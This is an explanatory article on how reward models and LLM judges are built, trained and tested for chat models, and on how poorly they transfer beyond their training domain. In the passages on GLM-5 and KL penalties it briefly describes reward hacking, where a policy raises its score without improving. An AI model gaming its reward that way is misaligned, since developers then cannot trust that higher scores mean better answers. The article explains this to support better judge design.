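# Reward models and LLM judges for general-purpose chat models: training, evaluation and the loss of transfer from narrow training

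## What reward models and LLM judges do in the making of a chat model

Reward models and LLM judges are machine-learning models that score or rank the answers of other models. "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and "judge" covers both. Developers use judges while they train a chat model, while it answers users, and when they test whether it is better than the previous model.

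A chat model starts as a language model trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Its developer then turns it into an assistant through post-training. The model first learns to imitate good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy. What it learns depends heavily on where the scores come from.

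For some requests, a short program can check the response, for example by running tests on code or comparing the last line of a mathematics answer with the known result. But such programs need a correct answer on file, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, and most requests to a chat model have none. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence apology to a neighbour for last night's noise, written without the letter u. A program can count the sentences and search for the letter, but it cannot determine whether the note would calm the neighbour down.

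People can score a chat model's answers, and Wolfe's *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation* treats human ratings as the reference standard, though it describes them as noisy, expensive and slow. Most of training produces too many answers for people to rate. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage with 8,192 answers to score at each update, or about a million over 120 updates.

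### Five ways to score one answer

A *verifier* checks an answer against an explicit rule or a known correct result. It is often a program but can be a model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a model for science and mathematics, where two correct answers can look different. Over 450 training steps, the model-based verifier beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average.

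A *scalar reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for the answer's quality. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. This training only teaches the model to score the better answer higher, so the number has no unit, and a score of 2.3 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

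An *LLM judge* gives its verdict in text. The simplest kind is a general-purpose model given grading instructions in a prompt. Wolfe notes that if another company owns the model, every call costs money, and the company can update the model and break comparisons with earlier results. Some developers therefore fine-tune their own judges.

A *generative reward model* is an LLM judge trained to write a critique and then a verdict, for use as a reward. The one NVIDIA built for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) takes a conversation, two candidate answers and, optionally, a list of principles to judge by. It returns a score for each answer and a third score that ranks them. Writing the critique is supposed to make the judge work out which qualities matter for each request. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) questions whether this works, because training usually rewards only the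 right verdict, and a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason. StepFun had the same problem and added a second model that lowers the judge's training reward when its reasoning is flawed. Chat models trained with the improved judge scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark StepFun tried.

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria against which a judge marks an answer. StepFun used rubrics for research reports, and its judge marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The "partially satisfied" marks often differed from experts' marks, so StepFun reduced the three marks to two before using them as rewards.

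Suppose the policy answers the request above with: "I am sorry for the noise last night. The party ran late, and I will end the next one by ten." A rival answer reads: "Sorry about the noise. It won't happen again." With invented scores, the five methods would treat the first answer like this:

| Method | Reads | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The answer | 1, for two sentences and no u |
| Scalar reward model | Request and answer | 2.3 |
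| LLM judge, prompted to grade from 1 to 5 | Instructions, request and answer | "4. Polite and specific, if a little stiff." |
| Generative reward model | Request and both answers | A critique noting the u in the rival's "about", then scores of 4 and 2 |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Request, answer and rubric | Apologises (weight 4): yes. No u (3): yes. Promises a change (2): yes. Sounds warm (1): no. Total: 9 out of 10 |

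The verifier would also give a 1 to "Zebra. Zebra."

### One answer at a time, or two

Pointwise judging scores a single answer, while pairwise judging picks the better of two. Wolfe considers pairwise judging better suited to subjective qualities such as tone, and its verdicts more stable because the judge can compare the two texts and needs no internal scale. Pointwise judging is better suited to either-or qualities such as factual accuracy.

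Comparing every pair of answers takes many more judgments than scoring each answer separately. Sixteen answers need 16 pointwise scores but form 120 pairs. StepFun avoids this by comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer and using the estimated probability that the answer beats the reference as the reward. NVIDIA's earlier recipe compared the policy's answers with one another in a cycle. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA, like StepFun, switched to comparing them with a fixed answer, in this case one written by Google's open model Gemma 4.

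Pairwise judges are also prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first, regardless of its content. Wolfe describes an early experiment in which the open model Vicuna-13B had a severe position bias as a judge until researchers fine-tuned it on 20,000 human votes. The standard check is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. *Consistent accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of zero, while one that picks at random each time gets 50% and 25%.

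### Four jobs for a judge

The first job of a reward model or LLM judge is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. For example, if the request is for an apology note, the policy writes several, and the judge takes the request and the notes as input and gives each note a score. Training then shifts the policy towards the notes with higher scores.

Scoring answers during reinforcement learning is the job with the longest history in chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, developers train a reward model on those choices, and the chat model (the policy) is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy and uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. Liu and colleagues date the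 use of reward models in language-model training to around 2022. Prompted LLM judges became popular about a year later, and reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 then drew attention to verifiers.

Many developers have since moved to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which doesn't use the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt (16 for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025)) and weights each by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, training pushes the policy towards the first and away from the last, and the middle two have no effect. The judge therefore has to distinguish between answers from the same model that are often similar. If it gives them all the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

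A KL penalty grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. It discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. StepFun used a very light penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the experiments in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used none. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, although a judge may still have labelled the pairs.

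The second job is best-of-N selection. The model writes N responses, the judge ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. The model itself does not change. Selection can help only when the responses differ in quality and the judge can detect the difference. NVIDIA tried this with Nemotron 3.5 Super on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. The model attempted each task five times, then served as the judge. It compared attempts in pairs, with six evaluations per pair to cover three criteria in both orders. The success rate rose from 62.7% to 71.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, choosing among three attempts added only 1.1 points.

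The third job is filtering training data. The judge reads a request and an answer, sometimes with a reference solution, and decides whether to keep the example. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had one model write solutions to 95,164 mathematics problems and another, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, check them against the reference answers. The 545,431 solutions that passed were used for supervised fine-tuning. Mistakes in filtering are hard to undo because the next model learns to imitate any bad answer that passes.

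The fourth job is comparing finished models. Two models answer the same request, such as one for an apology note, and the judge picks the better answer. A model's win rate is the share of wins it gets over thousands of requests. NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark has 3,713 prompts, each with a fixed answer to compare against the tested model's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, judges each pair in both orders, with an adjustment for length. Gemini is the *evaluation judge* here, separate from the *training judge* whose scores the policy learned to raise.

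Nemotron 3.5 Super is far ahead of the older Nemotron 3 Ultra by this measure, with a win rate of 52.67% against 34.27%. Human voters on Text Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers, rated them about equally, at 1420 ± 12 for Super and 1426 ± 7 for Ultra after an adjustment for style. The two evaluations use different prompts and the newer model had only 2,328 votes, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Still, a large gap in a judge's win rate does not necessarily mean a gap in human preference.

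### Which judges the laboratories use

Recent technical reports generally describe using verifiers where an answer can be checked and a learned judge everywhere else, but they differ on the kind of learned judge.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has dropped scalar reward models altogether. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each domain, meaning a kind of request with its own standards for a good answer. Rules and test cases supply the reward for easily checked tasks. For the rest, a generative reward model scores answers using rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says this arrangement gives "highly robust scoring" with only a small set of human annotations, but provides no figures alongside the claim. A model may also overlook the same faults when judging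 that it commits when writing. After training the specialists, DeepSeek merges more than ten of them into one model. For a final test on 30 Chinese office tasks, people compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them, because DeepSeek holds that automated metrics usually miss what makes such work good.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes a reward system for general chat that combines rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models because each has different weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover few cases. Scalar models are fast and steady but more open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better. Generative models are more resistant to reward hacking, but their scores are noisier. For mathematics, science, code and tool use, GLM-5's developers assigned a different judge or checking system to each domain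 and even to each data source.

NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 Super uses judges at nearly every stage. Automated checks filter the data for supervised fine-tuning. The main reinforcement-learning stage then mixes checkable and open-ended requests and routes each answer to the matching verifier or reward model. A few months earlier, in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA had used verifiable rewards first and RLHF in a later stage. After the mixed stage, NVIDIA trains specialists. The reasoning specialist gets its mathematics and science rewards from an LLM judge that checks final answers, and its coding rewards from running the code. Most of the chat specialist's training uses a generative reward model, which scores each answer by its average over a set of rubrics. Finally, NVIDIA distils the specialists into one model. This step uses no judge because the model learns from the specialists'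 word-by-word probabilities.

In all three pipelines, the checkable domains have their own tools, and a general judge covers the rest. For GLM-5, the rest includes writing, role-play, translation and all kinds of open questions. The data used to train such judges is much narrower. NVIDIA trained the generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on two collections of preference data and a synthetic safety set. The tests are narrow too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broader ones, and it covers six domains: factuality, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Accuracy varied even within those six, with the top-ranked model picking the best of four answers 98.4% of the time for staying on topic and 66.3% of the time for precise instructions.

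A developer who picks a judge by its average score would not see that difference, and would know even less about domains the test leaves out. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models have poor transfer, meaning they perform poorly on requests unlike those they were trained on. Training a chat model requires a judge that works on every kind of request users send, but most judges have been trained and tested on only a few kinds.

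## Building a judge from preference data

Much of a judge's narrowness comes from its data. Before training a judge, a developer collects prompts, gets several answers to each, labels the better answers, and chooses what kind of output the judge will produce. Each of these steps favours some kinds of request over others.

### Prompts, answers and labels

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, treat a judge's input as a draw from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses. The input can therefore differ from the judge's training data because users ask a new kind of question or because a new model answers an old kind of question differently.

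The developer decides what kinds of questions the judge is trained on by choosing where the prompts come from. For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 5,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used only creative-writing prompts and stories from Reddit.

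The response distribution depends on which models write the answers. Singh and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from each of nine models, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. If the two had come from different models, the judge could have learned to prefer the better model's style without checking the answer. Whitehouse and colleagues produced bad answers by having a language model alter each WildChat prompt and answer the altered version. If the request is for an apology for last night's noise, the bad answer might be a polite apology for a broken fence. A judge trained on such pairs gets plenty of practice at spotting answers that miss the request, but probably less at telling a warm note from a stiff one.

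Building a judge also requires choosing whose labels to use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human preference labels as judgments that people make under time pressure and while following particular instructions. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Human labels can also be indirect. For example, Raychev and colleagues counted whichever story had more Reddit votes as the better one.

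A stronger model can supply labels more cheaply. Raychev and colleagues trained a judge with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 21,000 of the Reddit pairs, then used it to relabel about 21,000 more for training smaller judges. The large judge agreed with the votes on 79% of the pairs held back for testing, so the smaller judges learned its preferences, which differ somewhat from those of Reddit voters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of scalar reward models, used human supervision to maintain label quality and LLM judges, guided by that supervision, to extend the labelling to 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated.

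Labels are cleanest when they are based on a known correct answer. Singh and colleagues used only such labels, so they could train their judges only on questions with known answers.

### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

Developers usually build a judge that returns a number by replacing the last layer of a trained language model. The original layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The new layer turns that state into a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The judge normally produces this number at the answer's final token, after processing the prompt and the whole answer.

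The preference pairs contain no scores to copy, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns any difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

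loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives one apology note a score of 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first note is 0.73. If the annotator chose the first note, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

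A pair affects the scores more when the model gives its chosen answer a low probability. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus that probability, which is 0.27 for the correctly ordered notes and 0.73 with the label reversed. It is only 0.02 for a pair that the model already orders correctly with a gap of 4 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls this a form of hard-example mining, because training concentrates on pairs that the model orders wrongly or separates by only a small gap. A drawback is that mislabelled pairs can also produce especially large gradients.

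Honest disagreement between annotators has a milder effect. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first note, the average loss is lowest when that note scores about 1.0 higher than the second. The difference in scores therefore reflects the share of annotators who prefer each note, at least when enough people have labelled similar pairs.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it, so the model may score every answer to one prompt around 2 and every answer to another around 50. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device" for this reason. The arbitrary offset is harmless in best-of-N selection and GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt, but it can cause problems in data filtering if a developer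 uses one cutoff for all prompts, such as keeping every answer that scores above 3.

The starting model and the data both affect which domains a scalar reward model handles well. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models and found that one collection of preference data helped most with safety and staying on topic, and another with factuality. In mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the data, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The researchers also questioned the usual advice to go through the data only once, since eight of their eighteen best models had gone through it twice.

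### Training an LLM judge to reach a verdict

An LLM judge keeps its last layer because it answers in text. Developers can train one in three main ways, all of which can start from the same labelled pairs.

In supervised fine-tuning, a larger "teacher" model writes a judgment of each pair. The developer discards judgments whose verdict disagrees with the label and trains the judge to imitate the rest word by word. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, collected about 109,000 pairs and had a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model judge each one against a list of criteria. They fine-tuned their judge on 20,000 of the judgments that matched the labels. This method needs a good teacher, and the judge is likely to pick up the teacher's habits.

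DPO also uses the discarded judgments. Each training example contains a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair of answers, and training makes the judge more likely to write the correct one and less likely to write the incorrect one.

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The judge writes several judgments of each pair, and each judgment earns a verdict reward:

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

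Whitehouse and colleagues compared judges trained on the same 22,000 pairs with their reinforcement-learning recipe and an earlier DPO recipe. They tested the judges on PPE, which has about 23,000 pairs with labels from human votes and checkable answers. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 59.8% with reinforcement learning and 54.1% with DPO. With 70 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 69.6% and 67.9%.

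Raychev and colleagues found a much larger difference between training methods for a 4-billion-parameter judge of creative writing. Before training, it agreed with their 32-billion-parameter judge 60.0% of the time. Learning from its own successful judgments brought it to 60.7%, imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning to 83.2%. The benefit of reinforcement learning depends on what the judge has already learned. Chen and colleagues' judge had already learned from a very large teacher, and the verdict reward raised its accuracy on human preferences only from 72.8% to 74.9%.

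Skipping supervised training can make a judge less accurate. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge with reinforcement learning alone. It scored 55.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, and often failed to reach a definite verdict. When they trained it to simply name the better answer before reinforcement learning, it scored 69.4%.

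Most of these recipes use GRPO, so the judge learns nothing from a pair on which all its judgments are right or all are wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only pairs that their judge got right two to six times out of eight, and used 5,000 of them.

GRPO can also cancel out a bonus. Raychev and colleagues gave their judge a bonus for being right with the answers in both orders. The bonus doubled every correct reward in the group, so dividing by the standard deviation removed it. Whitehouse and colleagues instead rewarded the judge only when it was right in both orders. On the checkable part of PPE, this raised their small judge's consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.4%.

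### Training a judge to give scores

Preference pairs can also train a pointwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues had their judge score each answer separately from 0 to 10, and rewarded both judgments if the better answer got the higher score. The order of the answers cannot affect such a judge, but theirs gave both answers the same score on 9.4% of pairs. Its consistent accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version. Pairwise verdicts were not more stable for these small judges, contrary to Wolfe's view.

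Some datasets have a score as the label, for example 5 out of 5. The verdict reward wastes much of this information, because a judge that gives the answer a 4 earns the same zero as one that gives it a 1. A squared-error reward is more informative:

reward = −(predicted score − labelled score)²

The 4 now earns −1 and the 1 earns −16. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, go a step further and replace the printed score with an expected score. Just before the judge writes its score, it has a probability for each score token. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected score. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.3 for a 4 and 0.6 for a 5, the judge would normally print 5, but the expected score is

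0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.5

With a label of 5, the squared-error reward is −0.25. *REAL* adds a second term that rewards a high probability on the labelled score.

The expected score is the important part. Once a judge is fairly good, it prints the right score in many of its judgments, and a reward based on the printed score treats all of these alike, however uncertain some of them were. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the squared-error reward on printed scores did no better than the verdict reward. The average correlation with reference scores, where 100 is perfect, was 63.4 with the squared-error reward, 64.1 with the verdict reward and 67.9 with *REAL*'s full method. The full method's advantage came entirely from tests unlike the training data. On the test most like the training data, the verdict reward was slightly ahead, at 93.7 against 93.2.

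Reading the expected score can help without any further training. It raised the average correlation of an existing judge, Prometheus-2-7B, from 59.1 to 60.7.

### Comparing the routes

| Judge | Labelled data in these examples | Computing per judgment | What a person can read | Adding a new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 80,000 to 26 million pairs | One pass over one answer | A number | New labels and more training |
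| LLM judge, verdict only | 20,000 pairs | One pass over two answers | A letter | A change to the prompt |
| LLM judge with written reasoning | 5,000 to 22,000 pairs for reinforcement learning; fine-tuning and DPO also need written judgments | One pass, then roughly 300 to 700 tokens | An explanation and a verdict or score | A change to the prompt or rubric |

Written reasoning can greatly reduce the amount of labelled data a judge needs. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on 20,000 pairs, and it averaged 84.2% across three benchmarks when it reasoned before its verdict. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same Qwen3 model averaged 83.2% after training on millions of pairs. These counts exclude the large amount of other data from which Qwen3 had already learned to reason. Generative judges also don't always score higher than scalar ones. In Whitehouse and colleagues'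 comparison, a 27-billion-parameter scalar model from DeepSeek scored 67.5% on PPE, against 62.2% for a generative model of the same size, with 237,000 pairs listed for each.

Judges that write out their reasoning need more computing time than scalar reward models, which process an answer in one pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a single pass as taking considerably less computation than generating text token by token. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured a judge that wrote out its assessment of each rubric criterion, and it used an average of 582 to 721 tokens per judgment, depending on the test. Judging 716 comparisons five times each took nine minutes on eight GPUs.

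Comparing answers in pairs can use many tokens in reinforcement learning. If NVIDIA's 8,192 answers per update came in groups of 16, comparing every pair within each group would take 61,440 judgments, or about 40 million tokens at 650 tokens each. *RRC* (2026) describes a version that needs fewer judgments because it compares each answer with a small set of fixed reference answers. With three references, the total would still be about 16 million tokens per update.

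A judge can also write out its reasoning only for difficult pairs. Wu and colleagues' judge first computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its opening token, and reasons only when those probabilities indicate low confidence. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned, with no loss of average accuracy. Using the opening token alone took even fewer tokens but cut accuracy to 77.6%.

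Yuan and colleagues built a judge that carries out the same rubric-based assessment in about 70 steps of internal vectors instead of text. This made it six to seven times faster than the written version, with slightly higher average accuracy, but developers can't read the assessment unless a separate model translates the vectors back into words.

Tests of the same judge are good evidence that an LLM judge can follow new criteria. For 398 pairs, Yuan and colleagues rewrote one criterion in the rubric so that it favoured a particular answer. By the end of the judge's reasoning, the average shift towards that answer was large enough to raise confidence in it from 50% to about 99%. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. An ordinary scalar reward model has no rubric to edit, because its criteria are implicit in the labels.

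### How generative reward models scale

Larger judges are usually better. In Whitehouse and colleagues' experiments, increasing the judge's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised its PPE score by almost ten points. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for verifiers that choose among 128 solutions to each mathematics problem. The chosen solution was correct 62.2% of the time with a 0.6-billion-parameter verifier and 79.0% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

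Raychev and colleagues also measured how the judge's size affects the policy. They used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train story-writing models, then rated the stories on the Elo scale. In their fitted trend, doubling the judge's size raised the stories' rating by 136 points when the judge gave only a verdict and by 116 when it reasoned first. A 136-point lead corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. With verdict-only judges, the gains continued even after the judge was larger than the policy.

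These figures are rough. They come from 16 training runs in a single domain, and one learned judge rated all the stories. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge also did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

Taking a vote among several judgments helps much less. With 32 judgments per pair, Whitehouse and colleagues gained 1.5 points on PPE for the small judge and 0.8 for the large one, while generating 32 times as much text. *Aletheia* (2026) reports a similar result for judges of computer code, where eight judgments per pair raised the best judge's accuracy from 73.2% to 75.6%. This is probably because reinforcement learning makes a judge's attempts more alike, so a vote combines fewer independent opinions.

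Longer reasoning is not reliably better either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, compared two ways of extending a judgment. A "breadth" judgment covers many criteria, such as clarity and tone, while a "depth" judgment works out its own solution before assessing the answers. They fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on 9,000 examples of each kind, of a mixture, or of ordinary judgments. The figures below are average accuracies on subjective preferences and on questions with an objectively correct answer:

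| Training judgments | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0% | 73.5% |

The format of a judgment therefore helps determine the judge's domain, as do the prompts, answers and labels. Reinforcement learning on 21,000 more pairs reduced the difference. The breadth and depth judges both scored 71.0% on preference, but the breadth judge scored only 71.5% on correctness, about five points below the judge that had started from ordinary judgments.

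## Testing a judge outside the domain it was trained on

Developers usually test a new judge on pairs that they held back from its training data. Those pairs share the training data's prompts, answer-writing models and labellers, so a high score is weak evidence that the judge will cope with anything else. A transfer test changes one of these conditions and measures how much accuracy the judge loses. Four changes come up again and again in practice:

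| What changes | Example, for a judge trained to choose between two solutions to a mathematics problem |
|---|---|
| The domain | Choosing between two apology notes |
| The judging format | Giving a single solution a grade from 1 to 5 |
| The questions | Choosing between solutions to problems outside the training data |
| The answers | Choosing between solutions by a model released after the judge's training |

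Liu and colleagues add harder questions to this list, and they consider scalar reward models especially likely to lose accuracy under such changes.

A judge may score lower on a test outside its training domain because it transfers badly, or because the test would be hard for any judge. To tell these apart, researchers need another result on the same test to compare with, such as a second judge's score.

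### Four judges on each other's tests

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested four judges from 2023 in the founding study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. All were open language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for judging. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one, and Auto-J to do both. Huang and colleagues ran each judge on the others' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible, and compared the results with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.

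In the first three tests below, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the figures are percentages of verdicts that match the label. In the Prometheus test, the judge gives grades, and the figures are correlations with reference grades, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
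| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

On their own tests, the fine-tuned judges look like cheap replacements for GPT-4. JudgeLM came within two points of it, and Prometheus beat it. GPT-4 wrote the labels for both tests, which probably gave it an advantage.

Prometheus was trained to grade single answers. When it had to choose between two answers on the JudgeLM test, its accuracy was 24.6%, against 84.2% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues then had it grade each answer separately and compared the two grades, which raised its accuracy to 54.2%. Much of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar format, but even in its own format Prometheus was 30 points behind GPT-4. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained to compare pairs, had trouble grading single answers. Their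 grades had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the reference grades, while Auto-J, which was trained in both formats, reached 0.61.

The judges' performance fell much less from one pairwise test to another. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM and Auto-J beat it. But all three pairwise tests consist largely of general instructions to a chatbot, so these results are better evidence about transfer to new datasets than to new domains. All four judges did worse on conversations with several turns, scoring between 48.7% and 55.2% on the MT-Bench test, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

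Huang and colleagues also changed what the judges had to look for. On HaluEval, a test of whether an answer contains made-up facts, Prometheus scored between 44.5% and 51.0% on yes-or-no decisions, and GPT-4 scored between 72.0% and 84.5%. Replacing Prometheus's ordinary prompt with one about factuality made no real difference. When asked to explain their reasoning before the verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM still produced their usual output. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had destroyed the judges' general ability to follow instructions. That conclusion is too strong for Auto-J, whose accuracy on a safety test rose from 71.8% to 86.9% with a prompt about safety.

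### Wrong answers that look better

LLMBar tests whether good presentation misleads a judge. In its four adversarial sets, each pair contains one answer that does what the user asked and another that doesn't but is more fluent, longer or otherwise more polished.

Across the four sets, the four fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, always below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. PandaLM's low of 16.5% is so far below chance that the judge must have been responding to something that usually went with the wrong answer, probably polish. The fine-tuned judges also did much worse than GPT-4 on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, scoring 53% to 70% against 93.5%.

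### A small classifier does as well

Huang and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned judges no longer used most of a language model's abilities. To check, they trained new judges on each of the four datasets. Some started from Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and wrote their verdicts as text. Others started from DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that can only assign labels or scores.

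DeBERTa scored 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, against 82.4% for Vicuna, and the two were almost level on the PandaLM test. DeBERTa was slightly ahead on the Prometheus test, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.83. It fell well behind only on the Auto-J test, 31.7% to 47.6%, possibly because many of those texts exceeded its 512-token limit.

The new judges also agreed with one another far more than with GPT-4. On the JudgeLM test, F1 (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100) was about 83 between the new judges and about 65 between any of them and GPT-4. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that fine-tuning had turned each language model into a classifier for one task. Similar scores don't prove that two models work in the same way, but the format failures also support this interpretation. A model that cannot follow instructions can score 81% in-domain, so a judge's in-domain score of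 82% is no reason to expect it to follow new instructions.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) propose a remedy called CascadedEval that the published version leaves out. The fine-tuned judge evaluates the cases where its confidence is high, and GPT-4 evaluates the rest.

The method measures confidence by the entropy of the judge's probabilities for each token it writes:

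entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and the method averages the result over the whole verdict. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.95 and "2" a probability of 0.05, the entropy is 0.20. At 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.67, which indicates much more uncertainty. The method then subtracts the entropy of the model before fine-tuning, to isolate the confidence that came from training as a judge.

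Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of the cases that JudgeLM was least confident about. This raised JudgeLM's average over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, with half as many calls to GPT-4. Sending a random half would have produced about 74.3%, the midpoint between the two judges, so choosing cases by confidence added roughly three points. The benefit was about the same for Auto-J.

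A cascade like this helps only if the judge has low confidence when it is wrong. The four tests did not include LLMBar, where a judge that consistently prefers polished answers may be wrong with high confidence.

### What later judges have changed

A developer no longer needs a proprietary model to get GPT-4's flexibility. The published version of Huang and colleagues' study includes DeepSeek-V3, an open model not specially trained as a judge. It scored within about five points of GPT-4 on the JudgeLM test and matched it on the other three. Newer fine-tuned judges are also less rigid. Yuan and colleagues' judge responds to edits in its rubric, and Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge from pairwise labels without the kind of collapse seen in Prometheus.

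A judge that does well on one test may not do well on another. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on two popular benchmarks. RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench has 620 difficult pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Random guessing would score 50% on either benchmark.

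| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | 88.4% | 55.8% |
| CompassJudger2-7B | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | 90.5% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 90.5% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (general model) | 89.9% | 67.1% |
| JudgePanel-14B | 91.3% | 74.5% |

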